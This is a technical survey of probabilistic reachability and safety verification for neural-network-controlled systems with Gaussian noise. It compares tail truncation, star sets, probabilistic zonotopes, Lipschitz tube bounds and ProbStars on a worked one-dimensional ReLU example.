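# Probabilistic reachability of neural network control systems under stochastic disturbances

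## Neural control loops with random noise, and the probability to be bounded

Probabilistic reachability analysis is the study of how likely a system whose motion is partly random is to enter a given set of states within a given time. In a neural network control system, a trained network reads the state of a physical process, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and computes the next input, such as a steering angle. The process responds, random disturbances push it slightly off course, and the network reads the new state, so the controller and process form a closed loop. Engineers want to know the probability that this loop ever enters a state they have marked as unsafe.

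The theory predates its use on neural networks. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) develops it for discrete time and tests it on the heating of several rooms. A switching rule decides which room gets heat, Gaussian disturbances act on every temperature, and the goal is to compute the probability that all the temperatures stay within a prescribed interval. The paper's equations hold for practically any controller, including a neural network, but using a network changes how hard they are to evaluate.

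Because of that difficulty, researchers compute bounds on the probability. A sound bound is proven to lie on the safe side of the true value under the stated model, which for a probability of failure means at or above it. Simulation gives an estimate, which may be close to the true value but still too low.

### The loop and its transition kernel

The usual model in discrete time is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))) + w(k).

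Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of n numbers. The controller π maps a state to an input, and f gives the response of the process without noise. The noise w(k) is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and is drawn independently at each step. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) poses the problem in nearly the same form. The noise-free map of the whole loop is F(x) = f(x, π(x)), so the next state is F(x) plus noise.

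The transition kernel T gives the probability distribution of the next state for each current state. For this loop, T(· | x) is a Gaussian with mean F(x) and covariance Σ, so the network affects only the mean. Most methods for these systems exploit this fact.

The problem also includes a safe set S of states and a horizon N, the number of steps that the safety claim covers. The failure probability is the probability that the state leaves S at least once within the horizon.

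### A one-dimensional example

The running example is a loop small enough to check by hand:

x(k+1) = x(k) + π(x(k)) + w(k), with π(x) = 1 − ReLU(0.5x + 1) + ReLU(0.5x − 1).

ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the most common activation function in such networks. This π has two hidden neurons and equals −0.5x clipped to [−1, 1]. It pushes the state towards zero with a force that is proportional to |x| up to |x| = 2 and constant beyond that. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the safe set is |x| ≤ 3, and the loop starts at x = 0.

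Ignoring the clipping gives a quick estimate of the risk of being outside the boundary. The loop is then x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), and its long-run variance v satisfies v = 0.25v + 0.25. This gives v = 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.577, so the boundary at 3 is 5.2 standard deviations from the mean. The Gaussian probability of being beyond that distance on either side is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step.

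This estimate is not a sound upper bound, because it errs low. The linear loop's correction keeps growing with |x|, while the real controller saturates at |x| = 2, so the real loop is outside at least as often. By numerical integration, running the clipped loop for one step from the linear loop's long-run distribution already raises the probability to about 3 in 10 million. The true probability would be hard to measure by simulation, because at such rates the state is outside only once in several million steps.

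### Where the randomness comes from

The initial state x(0) can be one source of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2024) gives x(0) a probability distribution. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) lets x(0) lie anywhere in a set and takes the worst starting point. This worst-case guarantee is stronger and doesn't require the engineer to specify how likely each starting point is. The running example has a single starting point, so it doesn't require a choice between these approaches.

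Fresh noise at every step matters more over time than a bad initial state, because it can push the state out of the safe set at any of the N steps. Since the draws are independent, the current state is a sufficient summary of the past. A gust of wind that lasts for ten steps breaks this assumption unless the modeller adds the wind to the state. The noise distribution usually comes from data, so it may be inaccurate. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (2025) addresses this by propagating whole sets of distributions.

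Sensor error enters the loop before the controller computes the control input, and it needs its own model. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) states that wrongly assuming perfect knowledge of the state can make the computed probability of meeting the specification too high.

### The network as controller, the network as model

In the loop above, the network is the controller and f comes from physics. When engineers have no usable equations for the process, they can instead train a network to predict its next state. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) study this kind of model, called a neural network dynamic model, with Gaussian noise added to its prediction in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*. They note that if the controller is also a network, composing it with the model gives a single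 larger network.

The same techniques work for both arrangements because the kernel depends on the network only through F. An enclosure of F over a region of states is enough to bound the transition probabilities out of that region. In the running example, the two arrangements are nearly the same. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the whole noise-free loop x + π(x) is a ReLU network with four hidden neurons instead of two.

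A proof about a learned model applies to the real process only as far as the model matches it. If f is known instead, the analyst must bound f as well as the network, which can itself take work when the physics is nonlinear.

### The exact recursion

Write p(j, x) for the probability that the state is outside S now or leaves it within the next j steps, given that it is at x. With no steps left there is nothing to compute: p(0, x) is 0 inside S and 1 outside. With j steps left, p(j, x) is still 1 for x outside S, and for x inside

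p(j, x) = ∫ p(j − 1, y) T(dy | x).

The failure probability over the horizon is p(N, x(0)). It is the integral, over all possible next states y, of the probability of y times the probability of failing from y with one step fewer left. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, derive the corresponding recursion for the probability of staying safe in a few lines, by conditioning on the next state and using the Markov property (the future depends on the past only through the present) to drop everything earlier. Abate and colleagues prove both recursions and show that the two probabilities sum to one from every state.

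The first step is easy in the running example. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

p(1, x) = Φ(2F(x) − 6) + Φ(−2F(x) − 6) for |x| ≤ 3.

At x = 0 this probability is 2Φ(−6), about 2 × 10⁻⁹. At the edge, x = 3, the noise-free map gives F(3) = 2 and the probability is about 0.023. The risk of the next step therefore varies by a factor of about ten million across the safe set, and any method that uses the single worst value everywhere will greatly overestimate the risk near x = 0.

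The second step already requires integrating Φ(2F(y) − 6) against a Gaussian density from −3 to 3, where F has three linear pieces. No elementary formula gives p(2, 0), but numerical integration yields p(2, 0) ≈ 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, of which the clipping contributes about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Unrolling the recursion gives the probability of surviving N steps as an integral over all trajectories x(1), …, x(N) that stay in S. Wherever F is linear along the trajectory, the integrand is a Gaussian density in N variables, restricted to a polytope (a region with flat faces). Such integrals have no elementary formula in general, so Laurenti and Lahijanian call exact safety probabilities intractable even for simple linear systems. The network splits the integral across many polytopes. With three linear pieces per step and a fixed start, there can be up to 3^(N−1) polytopes, about 10⁴⁷ for N = 100, and a controller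 with hundreds of neurons has far more than three pieces. With smooth activations such as tanh, the integrand is not even piecewise Gaussian.

Working forwards in time does not help. Figueiredo and colleagues start from the corresponding forward equation, in which the density of x(k) is the average of the kernel over the density of x(k−1). From a fixed start, the state is Gaussian after one step. Unless F is linear, the state is no longer Gaussian after the second step, and its density has no tractable form from then on.

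A fine grid handles the recursion well enough in one dimension, but with 100 points per axis, a six-dimensional state needs 10¹² points. Without an analysis of its error, the grid also gives only another estimate.

### Unsafe at one time, or ever

The word "unsafe" hides two different probabilities. One is the chance that the state is outside S at a particular step k. The other is the failure probability, the chance that it is outside at some step up to N. They obey

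largest single-step probability ≤ failure probability ≤ sum of the single-step probabilities,

and the gap between the two ends can be a factor of N.

Methods that push distributions or sets forward in time usually bound the probability that the state is safe at a single step, rather than over the whole run. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) defines a probabilistic reachable set as one that contains the state at a given time with probability at least 1 − δ. If that set lies inside the safe set S at step 50, the state is safe at step 50 with at least that probability, but this gives no guarantee for steps 1 to 49. To bound the probability of failure over all 50 steps, the analyst needs such a set inside S for every step and has to add up the δ's. Barrier certificates bound this probability directly, using supermartingales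 (random quantities whose expected next value is never above the present one).

In the running example, checking only the last step would miss nearly every failure. The noise-free map takes x = 3.1 to 2.1, and with noise the state returns to the safe set on the next step with probability about 0.96. Because excursions are rare and short, the sum of the single-step probabilities only slightly overestimates the probability of leaving the safe set at least once.

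As the horizon grows without limit, the probability of being outside the safe set at any single step settles at a few in 10 million, but the failure probability tends to 1. From every safe state, the noise has at least a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance of pushing the state out in one step, so the chance of surviving N steps is at most (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹)^N. Laurenti and Lahijanian state the general result that the probability of staying safe forever is zero when the additive noise has unbounded support, as Gaussian noise does, and the state can always leave the safe set. A safety guarantee for these systems is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a horizon, or at least a rate per step.

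### Why worst-case reachability fails

Before researchers considered random noise, they had built good tools for computing every state a network-controlled system can reach. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) divided the state space into cells and used a network verifier to find every action the controller might take in each cell. They then marked all cells that the dynamics could reach from there, and repeated this step after step. If the marked cells avoid the unsafe states, the system is safe. They tested the method on the mountain car problem, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must rock back and forth to gather speed. The controller had five hidden layers of 30 units, and the final grid had 341,523 cells. They proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state, even with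 a disturbance of up to 0.25 on a control input that takes the values −1, 0 and 1.

The proof requires the disturbance to be bounded. The same reasoning would work for the running example if the noise never exceeded 1 in magnitude, because a state within 2 of zero has a noise-free successor within 1 of zero, and adding the noise would leave it within 2. The state would then stay within 2 of zero forever. Gaussian noise is unbounded and its density is positive everywhere, so the loop can move from x = 0 to 3.5, or to 1,000, in a single step. The reachable set after one step is the whole line, which intersects the unsafe set, so the analysis returns "possibly unsafe" for every controller. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a system that only adds Gaussian noise to the state, whose reachable set is all of space.

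They add that even when the noise is bounded, worst-case analysis assumes it pushes the system in the most harmful direction at every step, which almost never happens. An obvious fix for Gaussian noise is to consider only noise within a bounded region and account separately for the tail mass, the probability that the noise falls outside it.

### Enclosing the network

Probabilistic methods keep only the worst-case treatment of the network. They still have to determine where F can send a whole region of states, because those points are the possible centres of the Gaussians.

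Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, layer by layer. The simplest version computes an interval for each neuron. In the running example with x in [−3, 3], the inputs to the two neurons range over [−0.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 0.5], so their outputs lie in [0, 2.5] and [0, 0.5], and π(x) lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. The true range of π(x) is [−1, 1]. The bounds are loose because they treat the two neurons as independent, though both depend on the same x. Adding x ∈ [−3, 3] to the interval for π(x) ignores this dependence again and loosens the bounds further, giving [−4.5, 4.5] for the noise-free next state. This interval is wider than the initial one, although the true range is [−2, 2] and the loop is contracting.

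*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) identifies the same general weakness, that plugging a network verifier straight into a reachability tool can give badly inflated sets. Its method for continuous-time systems first uses the verification algorithm CROWN to compute a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that bound the network from below and above on a given region.

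For a single ReLU whose input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line can be 0 or z. Substituting these lines into the example's network, with z below the first neuron and 0 below the second, gives

−(5/12)x − 0.25 ≤ π(x) ≤ −(5/12)x + 0.25 for all x in [−3, 3].

We can now substitute x before taking the maximum. The next state lies between (7/12)x − 0.25 and (7/12)x + 0.25, so over the whole interval it stays within [−2, 2], which is the exact range. The bound is this tight because the relaxation preserves the dependence of the control on x, so a large x comes with a strong push in the opposite direction.

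Jafarpour and colleagues observe that interval propagation is the special case of CROWN in which all the slopes are zero. The enclosure tightens as the region shrinks, so Mazouz and colleagues first divide the safe set into small regions and then compute one pair of linear functions for each. They report that relaxations of this kind are tighter than intervals but can be slow.

Star sets instead describe the set of possible outputs itself. A star set consists of all points c + Vα, where c is a centre, V a matrix of directions, and α a vector of variables subject to linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. The interval [−3, 3] is the star with c = 0, V = 1 and −3 ≤ α ≤ 3. An affine layer, which multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b, turns c into Wc + b and V into WV and leaves the inequalities unchanged. Stars therefore require less computation than polytopes in other representations, and *NNV*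 (2020), which presents a verification tool of that name, credits this property for the speed of its exact algorithm.

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes how a ReLU can split a star in two. Where the neuron's input is positive, the points stay as they are, and where it is negative, that coordinate becomes 0. Each branch adds one inequality on α. In the running example, the two neurons could give four stars, but one combination is impossible. The remaining three cover x below −2, between −2 and 2, and above 2, where F(x) is x + 1, 0.5x and x − 1 respectively. The split is exact, but the number of stars can double with every neuron whose input can be positive or negative, and the splitting starts again at the next time step.

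*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) avoids the split by introducing one new variable for each neuron whose input may be negative or positive, and confining it to the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the line joining the graph's ends over that input range. This keeps a single star, but the star includes some points the network never produces. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) classes the exact version as sound and complete and the approximate one as sound only. The approximate version misses no reachable output, but an overlap with the unsafe set may be a false alarm.

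## Cutting off the noise tails and paying for what is cut

The simplest way to apply worst-case reachability to Gaussian noise is to choose a bounded region W that contains most of the noise's probability mass, compute the reachable set assuming the noise always stays in W, and then, for each step, add the probability that the noise falls outside W to the failure probability.

The computation starts from R(0), the set of possible starting states. At each step, the analyst uses bound propagation or star sets to enclose the image of R(k) under the noise-free map F, then adds every point of W to every point of the enclosure to get R(k+1). If R(1), …, R(N) all lie in the safe set S, the state can leave S within N steps only if at least one of the N noise draws falls outside W.

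The bound on the failure probability follows at once. Write p for the tail mass of a single draw. The probability that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound, so

failure probability ≤ N·p.

If the draws are independent, all N of them stay in W with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives

failure probability ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The second bound is never larger, but the two hardly differ when N·p is small. With p = 0.0001 and N = 100, they are 0.01 and 0.00995. The union bound does not require the draws to be independent. It still holds for a gust that lasts ten steps, provided that each draw taken alone leaves W with probability at most p.

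Both bounds are sound but overcount in two ways. They treat every draw outside W as a failure, although most such draws are harmless when the state is near the middle of the safe set. R(k) is also still a worst-case set, so it includes paths on which the noise pushes towards the boundary at every step.

### What each cut certifies in the example

The noise in the running example has standard deviation 0.5, so a cut at c standard deviations keeps draws of size up to 0.5c. F halves a state of size up to 2 and moves a larger one 1 closer to zero. Since F is increasing and symmetric about zero, the farthest reachable state from zero at step k, m(k), follows m(k+1) = F(m(k)) + 0.5c, starting from m(0) = 0.

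| Cut (standard deviations) | Largest noise kept | Farthest state after steps 1, 2, 3, 4 | Steps certified | Tail mass per step | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.000063 | 0.00013 |
| 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6, 2.4, 3, 3.6 | 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0041 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5, 2.25, 2.75, 3.25 | 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0081 |
| 2.29 | 1.14 | 1.14, 1.71, 2, 2.14 | 10 | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | every horizon | 0.0455 | 0.37 over 10 steps |

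Cutting the noise at 4 certifies two steps with a failure probability of at most 0.00013. The true two-step value is 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound is about 1,500 times too high. Cutting at 3 certifies a third step but raises the bound to 0.0081. This cut leaves some room before the boundary, so it can be widened to 3.2, which brings the third step exactly to the boundary and halves the bound.

Cutting the noise at 2 standard deviations keeps values of size up to 1, the most the controller can withstand indefinitely, so this cut certifies every horizon. But each step loses 4.55% of the noise mass, and the total loss reaches 0.37 after 10 steps and 0.99 after 100. For a horizon of exactly 10, a slightly wider cut at 16/7 standard deviations is better. The reachable set then grows until it just reaches 3 at the tenth step, which gives a bound of 0.20 on the ten-step failure probability, compared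 with a true value of a few in a million.

The analyst therefore has to balance the size of the set against the probability mass lost. The set grows in proportion to c, while the tail mass falls roughly like exp(−c²/2), so a wide cut is worthwhile wherever the safe set has room for it. Over long horizons it no longer does, and the strength of the controller determines the cut. For this loop, no choice of c gives a useful bound over 100 steps.

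### Boxes and ellipsoids

The only sensible region to keep in one dimension is an interval, but in n dimensions the analyst must also choose the region's shape. The two usual shapes behave quite differently as n grows.

If the noise has n independent standard normal components, a box of half-width γ centered at the origin contains it with probability (2Φ(γ) − 1)^n, because each component must lie in [−γ, γ]. Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, set this probability to 1 − δ and obtain γ = √2 · erf⁻¹((1 − δ)^(1/n)), where erf is the error function. The squared length of the noise vector follows the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, so a ball that contains the noise with probability 1 − δ has a radius equal to the square root of that distribution's 1 − δ quantile. For noise with covariance Σ, the ball becomes the ellipsoid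 of all w with wᵀΣ⁻¹w at most that quantile.

For a tail mass of 0.001 the sizes are:

| Dimension | Half-width of box | Radius of ball | Distance from centre to corner of box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 3.48 | 3.72 | 4.92 |
| 6 | 3.76 | 4.74 | 9.22 |
| 10 | 3.89 | 5.44 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 4.42 | 12.2 | 44.2 |

The ellipsoid always has the smaller volume, since it contains the points where the Gaussian density is highest. In ten dimensions the box has about 14 times the volume of the ball. But volume is often the wrong measure, because the shape of the cut should depend on the shape of the unsafe set. If the safe set limits each coordinate separately, the box is better because it extends only 3.89 along each axis, against 5.44 for the ball. If the limit is on the sum of all ten coordinates, the ball is better because the box has a corner in that direction and extends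 more than twice as far. If only one direction matters, a slab of half-width 3.29 is enough in any dimension.

### Probabilistic zonotopes

For a linear loop the analyst can avoid cutting at every step, because sums and linear images of Gaussian vectors are again Gaussian. Probabilistic zonotopes, which Althoff, Stursberg and Buss introduced in 2009, exploit this. A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map, and a probabilistic zonotope adds a Gaussian term to it:

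z = c + G_d α + G_s ν.

Here α may take any value in the cube [−1, 1]^m, ν is a standard normal vector, and the columns of G_d and G_s determine how each component moves the state. G_d α represents errors for which only a bound is known, such as a sensor offset, and G_s ν represents the random noise. Multiplying z by a matrix A gives Ac + AG_d α + AG_s ν, and adding independent noise only adds columns to G_s. The analyst therefore keeps the full Gaussian part throughout the run and cuts off its tails once for each time of interest.

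Without clipping, a cut at the boundary would remove at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the probability per step in the running example. The union bound over ten steps would then be 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.20 for the step-by-step cut. This argument does not apply to the actual example, because with clipping the state does not stay Gaussian.

Modares and colleagues also study linear systems, but do not assume that the matrices are known. They record a trajectory, collect all matrices that could have produced it under the assumed noise, and propagate the state through that set. Their basic algorithm cuts off the tails of the disturbance at every step. The resulting reachable sets contain the trajectory up to step k with probability at least (1 − δ)^(k+1), which is the independent-noise bound with one extra factor to account for the chance that the true matrices lie outside the collected set. With δ = 0.001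 and 50 steps, the bound is about 0.95.

They then shrink the sets by separating two kinds of noise that the basic algorithm treats alike. The disturbances that acted during the recording are fixed but unknown, and the recorded data constrain them through linear equations. Each independent equation on the Gaussian part removes one direction of randomness, which shrinks the covariance and the set of candidate matrices. For future disturbances, which remain random, a linear program finds the smallest shifted and scaled copy of the assumed noise region that covers the estimates of the past ones. This second step needs more caution than the first, because future disturbances may be larger than any in a finite record.

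### Confidence ellipsoids through a network

Analyzing a control loop that contains a neural network requires a way to propagate a confidence region through the activations. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, start from an ellipsoid that contains the network's input with a given probability and look for a small ellipsoid that contains the output with at least the same probability.

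They replace each activation with quadratic relations that its input and output always satisfy. For y = ReLU(z) these are y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. A single neuron shows how such relations prove a bound. Suppose that z² ≤ r². Then

r² − y² = (r² − z²) + (z − y)² + 2y(z − y).

The first term on the right is non-negative by assumption, the second is a square, and the third is zero for a ReLU, so y² ≤ r². Nobody could find the right combination by hand for a whole network, so a semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, searches for the multipliers and the output ellipsoid together. The matrix has a row for every neuron, so large networks need a lot of computation.

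Passing through the network loses no probability, since every input in the first ellipsoid has its output in the second. But the analyst also has to cut the tails of the noise that enters afterwards, so N passes around the loop lose the tail mass N times, as they do with boxes. Ellipsoids give tighter sets than boxes because they can represent correlation between state variables.

The size of the first ellipsoid depends heavily on what the engineer knows about the input. For a Gaussian input in six dimensions and δ = 0.001, the chi-square quantile gives a radius of 4.74 standard deviations. Someone who knows only the mean and covariance must use Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a radius of √(n/δ), or 77.

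### Bounding the distance from the noise-free path

Another approach avoids truncating individual noise draws, even when the loop is nonlinear. It bounds the distance between the noisy trajectory X(k) and the noise-free trajectory x(k) from the same initial state. If that distance is at most r with probability 1 − δ, then enlarging the noise-free reachable set by r in every direction gives a probabilistic reachable set.

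Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, developed this for continuous time, where the noise acts at every instant and there are no separate draws to cut. Liu and colleagues carried it over to discrete time. Their radius at step t is

r = √(Ψ(t) · (ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ))), with Ψ(t) = σ²(L^(2t) − 1)/(L² − 1),

and Ψ(t) = σ²t when L = 1. The coefficients come from the proof. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, give the improved values ε₁ = log(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε², where the analyst may pick any ε between 0 and 1.

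The formula assumes that F has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that F never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor of L. It also assumes that the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ², meaning that in every direction its exponential moments are no larger than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². Gaussian noise satisfies this with σ² equal to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, and any bounded noise with mean zero satisfies it for some σ².

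In one dimension with L = 1 the proof takes a few lines. Let v(k) be the gap X(k) − x(k). One step of the loop maps it to F(X(k)) − F(x(k)) + w(k), and the difference of the first two terms is no larger than |v(k)|. Now consider cosh(λv), which depends only on the size of v and grows exponentially with it. Adding independent Gaussian noise multiplies its expected value by exp(λ²σ²/2), so after t steps the expected value is at most exp(λ²σ²t/2). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applied to cosh(λv), and with the best choice of λ, it gives

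P(|v(t)| ≥ r) ≤ 2 exp(−r²/(2σ²t)).

In n dimensions, Liu and colleagues replace cosh with the average of exp(λ⟨ℓ, v⟩) over all unit vectors ℓ, which they call the averaged moment generating function. The usual moment generating function would not work here because, in a nonlinear loop, the average of the noisy trajectories drifts away from the noise-free trajectory. They handle other values of L by rescaling the state at each step.

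Because of the exponential function, the radius grows only as √(log(1/δ)) when δ shrinks. An older argument bounds the mean square of the gap by nΨ(t) and applies Markov's inequality, which gives a radius of √(nΨ(t)/δ). At δ = 10⁻⁶, the factor √(1/δ) is 1,000, while √(log(1/δ)) is 3.7. Liu and colleagues show that no formula based on the same two assumptions can improve on how the radius depends on δ and n. The constants, however, can make the radius larger than necessary. For one step of six-dimensional Gaussian noise and δ = 0.001, the best ε gives a radius of 5.42σ, while the exact radius is 4.74σ.

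The dependence on L explains the advantage over cutting off the noise tails. When L = 1, the worst-case gap under a cut region grows in proportion to t, because the region allows every draw to push in the same direction. The radius grows like √t, because independent draws partly cancel. When L is below 1, Ψ(t) never exceeds σ²/(1 − L²). When L is above 1, the radius grows like L^t and soon becomes too large to fit in any safe set.

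### Shrinking the safe set by the radius

The radius so far covers one time step, but safety must hold at every step. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, give each of the N steps an allowance of δ/N, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(N/δ) in the formula. They also shrink the safe set by a margin of width r, instead of enlarging the reachable set by r, and check whether the noise-free system stays inside the smaller safe set. Any tool for deterministic systems can do this check, including the network verifiers built for worst-case analysis.

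Their scalar test shows how much this improves on cutting. The state follows x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) + w(k) with noise variance 0.001, starts at zero, and should stay within R of zero. The failure bound is 2N exp(−R²/(2Ψ(N))), which is 0.002 for R = 1 and N = 100. To certify the same interval by cutting, the analyst would have to cut the noise at half a standard deviation, which would make the failure bound practically 1. The 0.002 bound is still loose, because the state is exactly Gaussian here and its true tail probabilities over the 100 steps add up to less than 0.00017.

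They also tested a unicycle model steering around three obstacles. With δ = 10⁻⁴ and the obstacles enlarged by the radius, the program FOSSIL found a certificate for the noise-free system. None of 20,000 simulated noisy runs hit an obstacle. A failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would produce about two collisions in that many runs, so the result is consistent with the bound but doesn't show how tight it is.

In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues remove the factor N for loops with L = 1 by replacing the sum over steps with Doob's inequality, which bounds the probability that a supermartingale ever exceeds a level. The radius that covers step N alone then covers all earlier steps too. For contracting loops, those with L < 1, this argument gives needlessly large radii at early times, so they divide the horizon into blocks and apply the union bound across blocks. In their examples, the best block length was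 19 steps for L = 0.9999 and one step, which is equivalent to the plain union bound, for L = 0.99.

The same paper shows the practical effect of the radius on a control problem in which three masses joined by springs and dampers must keep safe distances. A predictive controller plans their motion subject to the shrunken safe set. The controller had no feasible plan for any δ below 0.04 when the radius came from the mean-square argument. With the new radius, it worked at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

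### The Lipschitz constant of a network loop

These test systems all have hand-designed controllers. With a neural network the hard part is L, and the running example shows why.

F has slope 0.5 near zero and slope 1 beyond |x| = 2, so L = 1. The noise-free path stays at zero, and the radius must not exceed 3. The Doob version bounds the failure probability over N steps by 2 exp(−18/N), which is 0.00025 for two steps, 0.0050 for three and 0.33 for ten. Cutting the tails is a cruder method but gives tighter bounds on this loop, at best 0.00013, 0.0041 and 0.20. The Doob bound is looser because it uses a single global L, which is the slope in the outer region, where the state almost never goes.

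Ignoring the linear pieces makes the bound much looser. A common way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices. For this controller the product is 1, twice the true value of 0.5. Adding 1 for the term x(k) gives L = 2 for the loop. The two-step bound then rises from 0.00025 to about 0.055, and the three-step bound is close to 1.

Restricting the analysis to the region where the loop contracts makes the bound much tighter. As long as the state stays within 2 of zero, the loop is identical to the one without clipping, which has L = 0.5. The probability that the real loop ever leaves [−3, 3] is at most the probability that it leaves [−2, 2], which is the same for both loops. Applying the radius formula with L = 0.5 and a margin of 2, then summing over ten steps, gives a bound of 0.043. This is about a fifth of the best bound from cutting off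 the noise tails, even though it treats a third of the safe set as unsafe, but it is still some ten thousand times the true value.

Liu and colleagues also use local constants, for a fixed-wing aircraft that follows a line over 200 steps. They measure distance in a weighted norm, in which errors can contract even when they don't in the ordinary norm, for instance when an error in speed turns into an error in position before it dies out. But they estimate the local constants from simulations, so a radius computed from them is also an estimate. It is a sound bound only if L comes from a proof, such as bound propagation on the network's slopes.

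## Probabilistic star sets

Probabilistic star sets, or ProbStars, retain much more information about a ReLU controller than a Lipschitz constant, which reduces the whole network to one number. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, and a linear map turns a Gaussian vector into another Gaussian vector. ProbStars use these properties to carry the distribution of the state through the network one region at a time. Tran, Choi and colleagues introduced them for single networks in *Quantitative Verification for Neural Networks using ProbStars* (2023), and later work extended them to control loops.

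A ProbStar keeps the centre c, the generator matrix V and the inequalities of an ordinary star set, and adds a Gaussian distribution for α, whose entries are called predicate variables:

x = c + Vα, with Cα ≤ d and α ~ N(μ, Σ).

*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines the probability of a ProbStar as the probability that a draw of α satisfies Cα ≤ d. This probability depends only on the inequalities and the Gaussian distribution of α, because the centre and generators only determine where the state is. Computing it requires numerical integration when there are more than a few variables.

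The state of the running example after one step is x(1) = 0.5α₁, where α₁ is a standard normal variable. As a ProbStar, this state has c = 0, V = 0.5 and no inequalities, so its probability is 1. If the analyst cuts α₁ off at three standard deviations, the inequalities are −3 ≤ α₁ ≤ 3 and the probability is 0.9973. The definition does not rescale the Gaussian to make up for the missing 0.0027, which the analyst must later count as possible failure.

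### One step through the loop

An affine layer changes c and V as it does for an ordinary star. It does not change the inequalities or the Gaussian, so the probability stays the same.

A ReLU splits a ProbStar the same way it splits an ordinary star. For neuron i, the added inequality is cᵢ + vᵢα ≥ 0 on one branch and cᵢ + vᵢα ≤ 0 on the other, where vᵢ is the i-th row of V. The probabilities of the two branches add up to that of the original set. If the new inequality contradicts the existing ones, that branch is empty and can be discarded.

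After the last layer, the control on each branch is an affine function of the same α as the state, say u = c_u + V_u α. For a linear plant, which responds to the state and the control as Ax + Bu, the noise-free next state is then

(Ac + Bc_u) + (AV + BV_u)α.

The result is another ProbStar with the same inequalities. The state and the control share α, so the step preserves the dependence between them, which interval propagation loses.

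In the running example, the first neuron of the controller has input 0.5x(1) + 1 = 0.25α₁ + 1, which changes sign at α₁ = −4 (the kink at x = −2). Below this kink, both neurons are off and the control is 1. Above it, the set splits again at α₁ = 4 (the kink at x = 2), where the second neuron's input, 0.25α₁ − 1, changes sign. Adding x(1) and the new noise 0.5α₂ to the control gives three ProbStars for x(2). The table omits |α₁| > 6, where the state leaves the safe set at step 1.

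| Region of x(1) | Inequalities | x(2) | Probability | Probability of being in this region and unsafe at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | −6 ≤ α₁ ≤ −4 | 1 + 0.5α₁ + 0.5α₂ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| −2 to 2 | −4 ≤ α₁ ≤ 4 | 0.25α₁ + 0.5α₂ | 0.99994 | 7.66 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 to 3 | 4 ≤ α₁ ≤ 6 | −1 + 0.5α₁ + 0.5α₂ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last column adds up to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the 2 × 10⁻⁹ from step 1 gives a two-step failure probability of 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, which matches numerical integration of the exact recursion. The best cut of the noise tails gave 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

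### The number of sets, and filtering

Exact analysis follows every branch. Only the list of sets is exact, since the probability of each set still comes from numerical integration. In the running example, every ProbStar splits into three at each step. No branch is empty, because Gaussian noise can carry the state through any sequence of regions. Ten steps therefore produce 3⁹ = 19,683 ProbStars with ten variables each.

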